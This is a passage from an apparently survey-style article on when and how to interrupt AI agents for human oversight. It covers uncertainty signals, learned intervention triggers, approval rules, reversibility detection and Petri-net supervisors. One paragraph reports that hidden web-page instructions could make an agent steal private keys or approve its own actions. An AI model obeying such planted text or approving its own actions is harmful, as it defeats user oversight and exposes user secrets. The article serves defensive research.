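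An alarm also has to leave time to act. *LM-X* (2026) triggers one when uncertainty rises suddenly. With the threshold set for false alarms in 10 per cent of successful runs, the alarm came an average of 1.54 seconds before failure across seven real-world tasks. That may be enough time for a robot to freeze, but probably not for a person busy with something else to respond. However, *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) finds that a model's confidence is often most reliable after it has made some progress, and suggests intervening then.

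### When new tasks differ from old ones

The ranking argument behind conformal prediction fails if the new task comes from a different source, since its score may then be more likely to land at the top. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, write that the guarantees "collapse" after such a shift. They use a more cautious version of conformal prediction that allows for some difference between the data and reality. Ordinary use can also cause a shift. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how people operate the robot as reasons why its guarantee doesn't strictly hold in deployment.

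When Karli and colleagues moved the objects and added new ones, their conformal thresholds raised many false alarms and performed close to chance. However, Sundarsingh and colleagues report strong results even on tasks that violate the assumptions behind their method's guarantee.

A model's probabilities can change even when the questions stay the same. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated models to keep the right answer among the plausible options 90 per cent of the time when answering alone. The rate fell to 74 per cent when the models first read the same wrong answer from several other agents.

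*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on robots that handle objects, lists "immature uncertainty-triggered intervention" among the field's persistent gaps.

### An agent at a command line

KnowNo could in principle stop the date-fixing agent at the right step. If the question at step 12 were "Which number is the day?", and the model gave 0.60 to the second number and 0.35 to the first, both answers would clear a threshold of 0.30. The agent would then stop and ask the maintainer, who could answer in two words.

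But nobody has asked the agent which date order to use. It is choosing its next command, and its four options might all rewrite the parser with the month first. The right answer would then be the fifth option, "an option not listed here", but if the model gave it a probability of 0.03, it would fall below the threshold and be dropped. The agent might still ask the maintainer for help, but only in choosing among four wrong rewrites. Calibrating on many tasks with hidden assumptions would lower the threshold enough to keep the fifth option more often, but the agent would also ask for help much more often on ordinary steps.

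Calibration would also take much longer. Ren and colleagues needed about four hours to label 400 tasks with several steps each. If each task involved three choices, that is 12 seconds per choice. At the same speed, labelling 400 coding runs of 100 steps would take about 133 hours, and judging a command in an unfamiliar repository takes longer than judging where a robot should put an object. The labels would also have to cover the kinds of work the agent will get after calibration. A new version of the model would assign different probabilities, so someone would have to recalibrate the threshold.

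After step 12, the agent's history contains its own notes and code that put the month first, which may make the model even more confident in that order. The calibration runs contain no such mistakes, so the threshold set from them offers no protection from then on.

A request for help also changes the rest of the run. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *READY or Not* that saved runs are enough to test a rule for reviewing finished work, but not a rule for intervening partway, because a saved run doesn't show what the agent would have done after the intervention. To compare two thresholds for the date-fixing agent, the maintainer would have to run it again with each one and answer its questions.

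## Whether uncertainty finds the step where help works

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, tested whether uncertainty signals point to the steps where help works. For each of 1,864 finished runs, they went back to every step except the last, gave the agent help there, and let it continue to the end. This let them see how each possible stop would have turned out, which helps in choosing between stopping rules.

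### Help at every step

The runs cover 932 tasks, which two models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, each attempted once. The tasks come from AppWorld (everyday apps), ALFWorld (simulated housework) and WebShop (a simulated shop). At each step, Li and colleagues tried four kinds of help separately, each in the form of a message to the agent:

- In reflection, the agent's own model compares its progress with the goal and names the next gap to close.
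- A critic checks the work in a copy of the environment and suggests a corrected next step, or sends nothing if it finds no problem.
- A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, chooses the agent's next action.
- In memory-based guidance, the agent's own model reads the run alongside a note about mistakes from other tasks, then writes a diagnosis and up to three next actions.

This produced about 82,000 continuations, or 44 per run, so the average run had about 12 steps. Li and colleagues call the results a stepwise outcome table. Each entry is the final score with help minus the original score. On AppWorld, where a run either completes the task or doesn't, 1 means help turned a failure into a success, −1 means the reverse, and 0 means the outcome didn't change.

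They also calculated 14 uncertainty signals for every step, none of which needs a state graph. Most come from the probabilities of the tokens in the agent's output. Perplexity, for example, is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If an action has four tokens and the model gave each a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If one of them had a probability of 0.1 instead, the perplexity would be 1.92. Entropy also takes into account the tokens the model didn't choose.

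Other signals compare the probability of an action given the history with its probability without the history. For a signal called P(True), the software shows the model its own action, asks whether the action is right, and records the probability of the answer "True". This adds about 35 tokens per step if the software keeps the agent's history in memory, but thousands if the model has to process the history again.

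### Failing runs are easier to find than helpful steps

The usual measure of how well a signal detects failure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the signal is higher for a randomly chosen failed run than for a randomly chosen successful one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1.

On AppWorld, a classifier that used all 14 signals from a finished run had an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. So uncertainty helps predict which runs fail, although the classifier still misranks more than a quarter of the pairs that match a failed run with a successful one.

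The signals were much worse at finding the step where help works. For each failed run, Li and colleagues ranked the steps by each signal and by how much memory-based guidance helped there, then compared the two orders. A rank correlation of 1 means the orders are the same, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. The best signal, P(True), had a median correlation of only 0.15 for both models. Every signal had a negative correlation in at least a quarter of the runs.

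P(True) was among the weakest detectors of failure for Gemma, and for Qwen it did slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.44. Across all 14 signals, the correlation between the rankings for detecting failure and for locating the step where help works was −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen. With only 14 signals, even −0.41 could be due to chance, so there is little evidence that signals that detect failure well are worse at locating the step. But there is also no sign that they are better at it, which a designer assumes when choosing a trigger by its AUROC.

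P(True) is still somewhat useful. The step it ranked first was the best place for help more often than a random step would have been, for both models and all four kinds of help.

Li and colleagues had each step judged right or wrong in hindsight. In runs that help could rescue, help worked best at steps in the middle, while the first wrong step was usually in the last third. Help also gained less after a step judged wrong than after one judged right. This may be because an early message can prevent a mistake that a later one would have to undo.

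### Hard tasks and bad runs

Even the AUROC of 0.73 may partly reflect the difficulty of the tasks rather than how the runs went, because failed and successful runs usually come from different tasks. A signal can score well simply by being higher on hard tasks.

A score can predict failure well without containing any information about what the agent did. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) gives the example of an imaginary model that solves 90 per cent of easy issues and 10 per cent of hard ones, where the two kinds are equally common. A score that is 1 for every hard issue and 0 for every easy one has an AUROC of 0.90. But alarms based on this score would go off where help is least useful. They would catch the nine in ten failures that are on hard issues, where a second attempt succeeds only 10 per cent of the time, and miss those on easy issues, where a second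 attempt would succeed 90 per cent of the time.

Results for real coding agents are similar. Shi and Assunção trained predictors on the text of runs by seven models on SWE-bench Verified. After 20 steps, the predictors had an AUROC of about 0.62. A score based only on how many other models had failed the same issue reached 0.92. Adding the text of the run to information about the issue's difficulty and which model was running did not measurably improve the predictions.

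These predictors read the agent's commands and output, not its token probabilities, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the 14 signals. But *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) raises the question of how much of a monitor's score remains when the successes and failures come from the same model on the same task. That question applies to monitors in general, including one with an AUROC of 0.94.

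Comparing steps within a run avoids this problem because they all belong to the same task. The correlation of 0.15 is therefore a fairer measure of how much the signals help in choosing a stopping point.

### The harm of needless help

In the stepwise outcome table, all four kinds of help lowered the average score when given at a random step of a successful AppWorld run. The worst kind lowered it by 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, which means that up to a third of Qwen's successful runs failed after an unneeded message. Some of the drop may come from restarting the agent partway, which can change the result even without a message.

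*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) found larger losses with a more accurate detector. The researchers trained a small critic model to predict whether a run would fail, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning, up to three times per run. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, undoing actions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64 to 38 per cent but left GLM-4.7's at 70 per cent.

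They explain the difference with two rates. The recovery rate is the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and the disruption rate is the share of successful runs that it ruins. Intervention improves the overall success rate only if

failure rate > disruption rate / (recovery rate + disruption rate)

If only success counts and the reviewer's time is ignored, a stop breaks even when the agent's probability of failure equals the disruption rate divided by the sum of the disruption and recovery rates. In a pilot on ALFWorld, the disruption rate was 56 per cent and the recovery rate 12 per cent, which gives a threshold of 0.56 / 0.68, or 82 per cent. The agent failed about 89 per cent of the time, so the formula predicted a small benefit. In the full test of 202 tasks, the largest statistically significant gain was 2.8 percentage points.

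Few people would leave an agent running for hours if it failed 89 per cent of the time. For help to benefit an agent that usually succeeds, the disruption rate must be very low. If the agent fails 20 per cent of the time and help rescues half of those runs, help must ruin fewer than one in eight of the successful ones. Vasudev and colleagues suggest measuring the rescue and disruption rates on about 50 tasks before turning on any automatic intervention.

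### Predicting the value of help

Li and colleagues use their table to train a monitor called VoS, for "value of steering". From all 14 signals and the step number, it predicts how much the final score would change if the agent got help at that step. They train it on successful runs as well as failed ones, so its predictions include the harm done by needless help. It always uses memory-based guidance, because letting it choose among the four kinds of help brought no overall improvement.

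VoS also limits the share of successful runs it may disturb. Suppose the training data has ten successful runs, whose highest predicted values are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.30. With a limit of 10 per cent, the threshold must lie between 0.12 and 0.30, so that VoS would disturb only the last run. The software tries limits of 5, 10, 20 and 30 per cent and keeps the one that gives the best results on the training runs. The share of successful new runs disturbed can still exceed the limit, because the threshold is only an estimate based on the training runs.

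One version waits until the run is finished, then restarts the agent from the step with the highest predicted value if that value reaches the threshold. The other gives help during the run, at the first step whose predicted value reaches the threshold. Both versions help the agent at most once.

| Benchmark | Model | No help | VoS after the run | VoS during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, tasks completed | Gemma | 69.0% | 73.4% | 73.6% |
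| | Qwen | 65.5% | 66.5% | 66.6% |
| ALFWorld, tasks completed | Gemma | 74.5% | 85.2% | 82.6% |
| | Qwen | 52.5% | 78.4% | 71.1% |
| WebShop, average score | Gemma | 66.7% | 72.3% | 72.6% |
| | Qwen | 62.5% | 67.1% | 65.6% |

VoS improves all 12 results, by an average of 7.8 points and a median of about 5. Almost half of the total improvement comes from Qwen on ALFWorld. There, giving help once in every run raises the success rate to 69.0 per cent, so choosing when to help during the run adds only about 2 points. On AppWorld, however, helping in every run lowers Qwen's result by 9.9 points.

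With the limit set between 5 and 30 per cent, VoS would stop 3 to 21 successful runs in every 100 of Gemma's AppWorld runs, but there would still be a net gain of four or five completed tasks. Raising the limit to 100 per cent made the results worse in nine of the 12 settings.

On AppWorld with Gemma, Li and colleagues trained the same monitor to predict failure instead of the value of help. For finished runs, this change lowered the success rate from 73.4 to 69.3 per cent, almost the same as with no help. For live runs, it lowered the rate only from 73.6 to 72.5 per cent, which is less than the usual variation between tests. The evidence for predicting the value of help is therefore much stronger for going back over finished runs than for stopping live ones, but going back doesn't help the maintainer if the agent has already published the package.

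Restarting alone might also account for some of the gain. Li and colleagues checked this by restarting runs at the same steps with no message and subtracting the result. VoS was still the best method in 10 of 12 settings. For Qwen on AppWorld during the run, though, the message added nothing beyond the effect of restarting.

*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) explains why a prediction of failure is a poor guide to action. The researchers replayed ALFWorld runs to a chosen step, then tried three options from there: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert program, and quitting. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 70 per cent, handing over was the best choice at 46 per cent of steps and quitting at 48 per cent. The risk score could not separate the runs that an expert could save from those that would fail anyway.

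Zhang and colleagues made a confidence score more accurate as a probability, reducing its average calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but the decisions based on it were no better. The adjustment changed the scores but not their order, so a threshold could only pick out the same groups of runs as before.

Training on the results of handing over worked much better. It reduced the average loss relative to the best available choice from 0.51 to 0.09. In a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when called, a controller trained this way handed over 35 per cent of runs and succeeded in 45 per cent. A controller based on failure risk handed over 48 per cent and succeeded in 37 per cent. The live test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better handoffs and how much from better decisions to quit. The benefit was small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only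 help available was having the same model check its answer.

### Earlier triggers

Li and colleagues compared VoS with five triggers from earlier work. VoS beat the best of them in 11 of 12 settings, and its average lead across all 12 was 2.9 points.

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a system, AUQ, in which the agent gives a confidence between 0 and 1 with each action. If the confidence falls below a threshold, the software sends the agent's own stated concerns back to it and requests a new answer. This needs no access to token probabilities, so it works with any model. However, when Li and colleagues asked Gemma for its confidence, it gave 1.0 at 86 per cent of steps, so the score could not distinguish most steps from one another. They therefore based their version of AUQ on the model's evaluation of its own actions.

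*ReDAct* (2026) hands a step to a larger model when the agent's uncertainty is high. A preliminary test compared uncertainty in the agent's reasoning with uncertainty in the action that follows. The agent took 2,411 steps across 100 ALFWorld tasks, and GPT-5.2 labeled 856 of them wrong. Uncertainty in the reasoning was a less reliable signal, so ReDAct uses only uncertainty in the action. The labels show which steps were wrong, but not whether help at a given step would have changed the result.

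*Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) reports that high uncertainty doesn't always mean that help will be useful, and that the relationship can reverse from one task or model to another. Its method, DIAL, therefore learns the direction of the relationship from examples in which it tried extra help. Getting the direction wrong can be worse than giving no extra help. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, a method with a fixed direction used 16 times as much computation as the agent alone but succeeded 32.2 per cent of the time, compared with the agent's 37.0 per cent. DIAL had the highest success rate in 16 of 18 combinations of task and model.

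The remaining two triggers use entropy. One combines it with the step number to predict success, and the other, DS-MCM, responds when the entropy of the agent's reasoning differs from its usual level in successful steps.

Li and colleagues compared only the triggers, not the complete systems. They left out AUQ's memory and replaced DIAL's method of improving actions, which needs access to the benchmark's own scoring. They also gave DIAL and both entropy triggers the same memory-based guidance as VoS. On AppWorld, DIAL and the trigger that combines entropy with the step number gained at most 1 point. DIAL beat VoS in one setting, Qwen on WebShop during the run, with 66.0 per cent against 65.6.

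### Confidence in steps and confidence in runs

An agent's confidence estimates are calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when its stated confidence is 70 per cent, and likewise for every other value. Even if the confidence for each step is calibrated, multiplying those confidences may not give a calibrated confidence for the whole run. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example.

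Suppose a run has two steps that must both succeed, and the same fair coin toss decides both. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated for each. Multiplying these confidences gives the run a 25 per cent chance of success. With the same step confidences, the run actually succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never if the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails.

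For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, the exact chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the results of the two steps. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, independent steps give 81 per cent. A correlation of 0.5 raises this to 85.5 per cent.

The steps of the date-fixing run are strongly correlated. Suppose rewriting the parser, writing the tests and publishing are all correct if the month comes first, and all wrong otherwise. If the month comes first in 60 per cent of similar libraries, each of the three steps has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Multiplying these gives about 22 per cent, but the chance that all three are right is 60 per cent, because they depend on the same guess. The product also doesn't show that the agent made this guess at step 12.

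Lin and colleagues measured this effect on ALFWorld. Beyond the first few steps, multiplying the success rates of individual steps underestimated how often runs stayed on track, for both models they tested. This suggests that a 37 per cent chance of success for a 100-step run with 99 per cent reliable steps is too pessimistic for agents of this kind, because it assumes errors are independent.

The multiplication works if a step counts as right only when the run can still succeed after it. The run's chance of success is then exactly the product of each step's chance of being right, given that all earlier steps were right. But nobody can observe during the run whether a step is right in this sense. To label step 12 correctly, the maintainer would already have to know that the agent will not recover from its assumption.

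An agent's stated confidence may be of little use even before anyone multiplies it. Lin and colleagues found that, across four models and runs of up to 50 steps, stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken so far. Averaging over all points in the runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only late. A trigger that looks well calibrated on average could therefore fail to fire towards the end of a long run, when the agent is close to publishing.

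### Disagreement between repeated runs

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to run the agent several times and check whether it does the same thing each time. This doesn't require token probabilities or a statement of confidence from the model. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions, for 8,000 runs in total. The agents could search for articles, read them, and give an answer.

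When a model followed at most two different sequences of actions in its ten runs, it was right 82 to 87 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 41 to 65 per cent when it followed four or more. Measures of disagreement between runs predicted wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.78. In a comparison on 100 questions with three of the models, disagreement scored between 0.65 and 0.74, while the models' stated confidence scored between 0.48 and 0.55, close to guessing.

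Question difficulty explains part of the link between consistency and correctness. After Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the link remained for three models but disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A supervisor could run the agent three times and call a person whenever the answers differ. For three of the models, the unanimous answers were right 87 to 88 per cent of the time and covered 54 to 62 per cent of the questions. For Gemini 3 Pro, unanimous answers were right only 73 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 72 per cent for a single run.

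Mehta's figures also suggest that stopping when a model's answers disagree works better than stopping at random, but that most of the stops would still be needless. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right in 81.5 per cent of single runs. Its three answers agreed on 61.8 per cent of questions, and 87.8 per cent of those answers were right, so a single run must have been right about 71 per cent of the time on the remaining questions. About 71 per cent of the calls to a person would therefore have been needless, compared with 81.5 per cent if the supervisor had picked questions at random. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures are about 58 and 74 per cent.

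Disagreement between runs gives little guidance on where in a run to stop. In half of Llama's tasks, runs had diverged by the second step, but agreement at that step predicted the final result with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60 across the four models. Runs may differ there just because they use different searches that lead to the same article. Similarly, the ten agents in *GraphACM*'s salt-shaker task started differently and all succeeded.

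Consistent mistakes, such as putting the month first in every run, are harder to deal with. In between 5.5 and 10 per cent of tasks, the runs followed at most two sequences of actions and the majority answer was wrong. These tasks made up 61 per cent of Claude's errors.

Three runs also take three times the computation, and they have to be independent. In Mehta's experiment, searching and reading left the articles unchanged, but a coding agent changes files, so one run could affect the next.

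### Longer runs and human help

For a 100-step run like the date-fixing one, a stepwise outcome table would need 99 × 4 = 396 continuations. If each took as long as the rest of the original run, the agent would take almost 20,000 extra steps. Building the table would also require an environment that can be restored to any step and a final score more reliable than the agent's own tests.

The results may not carry over to a new agent or task, since the best signals varied by model and benchmark, and VoS needs new training data for each combination of benchmark, model and kind of help. The tests covered only open-weight models of moderate size on tasks of about a dozen steps, much shorter than the hours-long tasks that are difficult to supervise. A longer run has more places to stop and more time for an early mistake to affect later steps, but nobody has measured whether the signals would find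 the right step more or less often.

The best steps at which to help depended on the kind of help. Within a failed run, the rankings of steps for the four kinds of help were only weakly related, with average rank correlations between 0.02 and 0.19. None of the help came from a person, and the best steps for human help may also differ.

At step 12, the maintainer can tell the agent that the day comes first in dates, which a model can't do if the date order isn't in the repository. The reflection prompt includes instructions to list what the task requires and note what rests only on an assumption, but the model would have to notice that the date order was missing before it could note that assumption.

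Measuring the value of human help in the same way would take about 680 hours for the 1,864 short runs alone, assuming one two-minute answer at every non-final step.

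## Stops before actions that cannot be undone

A supervisor can stop an agent before a dangerous action without predicting whether the run will fail. Publishing the date library is one such action, since a review beforehand is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above about 0.7 per cent. It is harder to recognise which other actions are dangerous in the same way.

### Learning which changes are one-way

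Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, tried to learn this from an agent's recorded experience, without any labels. They trained a classifier to look at two observations from the same run, in random order, and guess which came first. For two states s and s′, it estimates

ψ(s, s′) = P(s came before s′, given that both occurred in the run)

If an agent wanders back and forth between two rooms, "in the left room" comes before "in the right room" about half the time, so ψ, the probability that one state comes before the other, is close to 0.5. "Vase whole" always comes before "vase broken", so ψ is 1. The program estimates ψ for the states before and after an action, and treats the action as irreversible if ψ is above a threshold.

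Grinsztajn and colleagues used this estimate to steer an agent's exploration and filter its actions. They report that in some simple simulated tasks, the agents never failed and caused no side effects. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) used a reversibility classifier to decide when a learning agent needs outside help. The classifier checks whether the agent's current state is already irreversible, so it can help rescue a stuck robot but acts too late to prevent irreversible damage, such as a broken vase.

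*Learning to Undo* (2025) lists several weaknesses of the 2021 method. The classifier compares only observations within a fixed time window, so it can miss a way back that takes longer. It also applies one threshold to the whole environment, and someone has to retune it for each new environment.

The method would work badly on a coding agent. If the state is the agent's whole text history, which only grows, the shorter history always comes first and every action looks irreversible. Describing the state by the contents of the files would help, but agents rarely restore an old version of a file when the current one works. An old parser would nearly always come before its replacement, so the classifier would judge the edit irreversible, although version control can reverse it in a second. The classifier measures whether agents go back, not whether they could. It also needs runs in which a vase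 broke to learn that a broken vase doesn't mend.

Even a perfect reversibility detector would cause many needless stops. In one of the grid puzzles in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), the agent has to collect coins that disappear when it picks them up, so it can't finish without irreversible actions. In another, it has to push a box aside. It can push the box back, but then it ends up on the other side of the box and can't return to the exact starting state. A detector that required an exact return to that state would flag this harmless push.

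### Who decides which actions need approval

Developers of language-model agents usually list which actions are risky. Magentic-UI, an open-source Microsoft agent that browses the web and runs code, combines such a list with a model's judgment (*Magentic-UI*, 2025). The developer labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user before every "always" action and carries out every "never" action, such as scrolling, without asking. For each "maybe" action, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether the user has to approve it. Users can also choose to approve every action.

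The model is needed because the list describes types of action, and the same type, such as a click, can open a menu or pay for a pizza. A coding agent's shell has the same problem because one tool runs every command. The paper's evaluations cover task performance, usability and resistance to attacks, but none of them compares the model's decisions with correct ones.

A study in which 12 people used the agent for an hour, on tasks that included ordering a pizza, comes closest to measuring needless stops. Six of them thought the approval for adding an item to the cart was unnecessary. Several wanted approvals for payments, and individual participants mentioned sending emails and subscribing to services. Two preferred more approvals than were strictly necessary. Three found it excessive to have to approve a changed plan when they had asked for the change.

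The formula for the value of a stop explains why people objected to stops at the cart but not at the payment. Suppose an approval takes 6 seconds, the user catches 90 per cent of errors, and the interruption does no other harm. If removing a wrong item from the cart takes 12 seconds, asking saves time on average only when the chance of an error is above 56 per cent. If a wrong order wastes 30 minutes, asking saves time when the chance is above 0.4 per cent.

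The paper also tested 24 attacks, including fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions for the agent. None worked in the default configuration, but it's unclear how much the approvals contributed, because the agent also ran in a sealed environment without the user's passwords. With the protections turned off, instructions on a web page could make the agent steal private keys, or log into its own interface and approve its own actions. An approval rule therefore protects the user only if the agent can't give the approval itself.

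A model that judges an agent's actions may read the same malicious text as the agent. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* therefore recommends that fixed rules make the final decision, with a model's opinion only as an extra input. Its baseline lets agents read data freely and requires one reviewer for low-risk changes. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. If nobody answers in time, the system should normally block the action. In Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a "user confirmation" setting pauses the agent before it runs a specific function and shows the user the function's name and inputs.

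*Building the Web for Agents* (2025) argues that website owners should help set the rules, because a bank needs different approvals from a news site and an agent's developer can only guess at them. The bank knows which of its buttons move money. But a malicious site would have good reason to label its buttons as harmless, so the developer couldn't rely on labels alone.

### Approving by habit

AWS warns that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals". This is plausible, but the guidance contains no measurements. In the Magentic-UI study, three participants trusted the agent's results while doubting how it had obtained them, which is weak evidence of a related habit. One noticed that the agent was looking for aquarium prices somewhere other than the official website but trusted it anyway.

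A high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without looking. If 98 per cent of requests are fine, a careful reviewer and someone who clicks "approve" every time will have nearly the same approval rate. To tell them apart, a developer could insert requests known to be bad and count how many the reviewer rejects. That would measure c, the chance of catching an error, which determines whether the pause is worth having. For the maintainer's release, a fall in c from 60 to 10 per cent would raise the break-even chance of an error from 0.7 to about 4 per cent.

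Some systems use past approvals to ask for permission less often. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three levels of control, in which the agent acts freely, notifies the user, or waits for permission. The system can adjust the levels to the user's behaviour, so that someone who always approves web searches no longer has to. This is sensible for searches but would be dangerous for publishing. Even if the maintainer checked every release carefully, she would need about 430 good ones in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 0.7 per cent. If she approved them by habit, her approvals would not be evidence that the releases were good.

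AWS allows standing approvals but recommends limiting each one to a specific command, form of input or resource. For example, an approval could cover running the test suite, but one that covered every shell command would remove the review altogether.

### Approving without seeing what follows

A careful reviewer can still approve a bad action if its consequences come later. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) describes an agent that proposes a cheap flight with a one-hour layover, which the user approves because the price is good. He and Lim suggest showing the user several simulated futures instead. In their example, the cheap flight has a 30 per cent risk of delay, while a later flight costs $50 more and avoids the problem.

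This is a proposal without an experiment, and its value depends on whether the simulations are accurate. A language model asked to predict the future may invent things or be too optimistic, as He and Lim note. The simulation is more trustworthy when the software can try the action in a safe copy of the real system.

That would work well for the date bug. In an ordinary request for approval, the maintainer would read that the agent wants to publish a new version and that all tests pass. At the same pause, the harness could also run the old and new parsers on a few dates and show her that "03/04/2026" now means 4 March. She would probably notice the mistake at once, because she knows that the library puts the day first.

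### Asking at two steps out of seven

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, study when an agent should ask for help if each question carries a penalty. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, while the overseer chooses whether to trust or oversee. If the agent asks and the overseer chooses to oversee, the overseer can replace the action or halt the task. Otherwise, the agent's proposed action goes ahead.

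In one example, a user is hosting a party at 8 pm and tells an agent to give everyone invited by email access to a smart lock. The agent can safely search the emails and extract names, but two later decisions are ambiguous. The user hasn't said which emails count as invitations, and an agent that guesses has an 80 per cent chance of letting in the wrong people. Nor has the user said when access should end, and guessing there has a 75 per cent chance of causing harm. Each mistake costs 40 points, and completing the task earns 30. An agent that never asks can therefore expect

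30 − 0.80 × 40 − 0.75 × 40 = −32

If the agent asks about the guest list, the task halts 30 per cent of the time, which gives a reward of 6. If the task continues, asking about the duration leads to an outcome worth 27 or 30. Overman and Bayati give an expected reward of about +21 for asking at these two decisions and −18 for asking at every step.

These two figures use different prices. The figure of −18 charges 6 points per stop, 3 for asking and 3 for overseeing. The figure of +21 charges only 3 per stop and ignores the chance that the task halts. The last column below charges 6 points per stop throughout, includes the halts, and assumes the 27-point outcome when the task continues:

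| When the agent asks | Stops | Reward given by Overman and Bayati | Reward with the same price throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | −32 | −32 |
| At the two ambiguous decisions | 1 or 2 | about +21 | +10.5 |
| At every step | 5 or 7 | about −18 | −17.7 |

Asking at the two ambiguous decisions is still clearly best. Two stops placed at random among the seven steps would hit both in only one run in 21. Few stops at these decisions are needless, because an agent that guesses gets both right only 5 per cent of the time.

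But the result depends heavily on those high risks. If each guess had less than about a 24 per cent chance of causing harm, never asking would be better than asking twice. Claude Opus 4.5 assigned the risks when it turned the scenarios into state graphs, and Overman and Bayati set the penalty for asking so that selective asking would be best. The example illustrates the trade-off but is not evidence of how often a real agent should ask.

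The larger experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark of tasks with incomplete instructions. Two copies of a language model, one playing the agent and the other the human, were trained on 114 scenarios and tested on the other 30. The agent learned to ask at 99.4 per cent of risky steps and 3.9 per cent of safe ones. If there were five safe steps for every two risky ones, as in the smart-lock task, about 9 per cent of its questions would come at safe steps.

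This separation is much better than the uncertainty signals achieved, but the task was easier because each risky step was written around a known ambiguity, even though the descriptions didn't label any step as risky. Oversight at a risky step also always prevented the harm, which real reviewers can't guarantee. The overseer can't intervene unless the agent asks, so the method doesn't protect against an agent that doesn't see the risk.

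The two questions about the lock resemble the one the date-fixing agent should have asked at step 12. Someone who lists what the request leaves open might find that question, but a rule that covers only irreversible actions would miss it, because at step 12 the agent only reads a file.

### Working backwards from what must never happen

An action can be harmless in itself but make later harm impossible to prevent. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* describes a supervisor that uses a Petri net to look for such actions. A Petri net is a diagram in which "places" hold marks and "transitions" use up marks and create new ones. A mark might represent an approval, an unused budget or a finished test. The arrangement of marks, called a marking, is the state.

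The supervisor can refuse the agent's commands, but it can't refuse events such as a server failure or a person's decision. It starts with all the markings the system can reach and works backwards:

1. Remove every marking that the designer has forbidden.
2. Remove every marking from which one uncontrollable event could lead to a removed marking.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing more to remove.

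The supervisor then blocks any command that leads to a removed marking. Blocking every command would also be safe, so a further rule removes markings from which the agent could never finish the task or hand it over.

In their paper, Gu and Zhu apply this to an agent that releases software. No release may go live during a freeze, when an incident has halted all releases. In one version, a release goes live automatically some time after the agent starts it. The computation first removes the state "release under way, freeze in force", because the release could go live at any moment. It then removes the state "release under way, no freeze", because an incident could start a freeze before the release goes live. The supervisor therefore has to refuse the command that starts a release, so the agent can never release anything.

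Gu and Zhu solve this by adding a separate "publish" command after the release is ready. The supervisor can refuse this command during a freeze. The system can then reach 32 markings, and the supervisor blocks only the two forbidden ones. The supervisor can now let an approved release start, because it can still refuse to publish the release if a freeze begins before it goes live.

The guarantee covers every possible order of commands and events in the net, including commands from an agent that has been tricked. A cut in a state graph can also block every known route to harm, but this method additionally accounts for moves that nobody can block. For the guarantee to hold in the real system, four assumptions must be true:

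- The net starts in a marking that matches reality, with no approval that nobody gave.
- Each real action or event changes the system as the net predicts. A command to delete the live database must not count as deleting a test copy.
- The forbidden markings include every unsafe situation.
- Nothing bypasses the supervisor. The agent can't call the release service from its own shell, and the supervisor hears about every incident.

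Meeting these assumptions takes a lot of work. The release net has 20 places and 18 transitions, and Gu and Zhu built it by hand for one fairly simple workflow. They think errors are most likely in the software that translates the agent's requests into transitions. A coding agent with free use of a shell would need much tighter restrictions before any such guarantee applied.

In a simulation, a script played the agent and sometimes tried to start a release without approval. The supervisor stopped every attempt, and it also refused about 1.5 premature but otherwise legitimate commands per run. After each refusal, the script continued with the right next step. A language model might instead repeat the refused command or give up, so the simulation doesn't show how much the refusals would disrupt a real agent.

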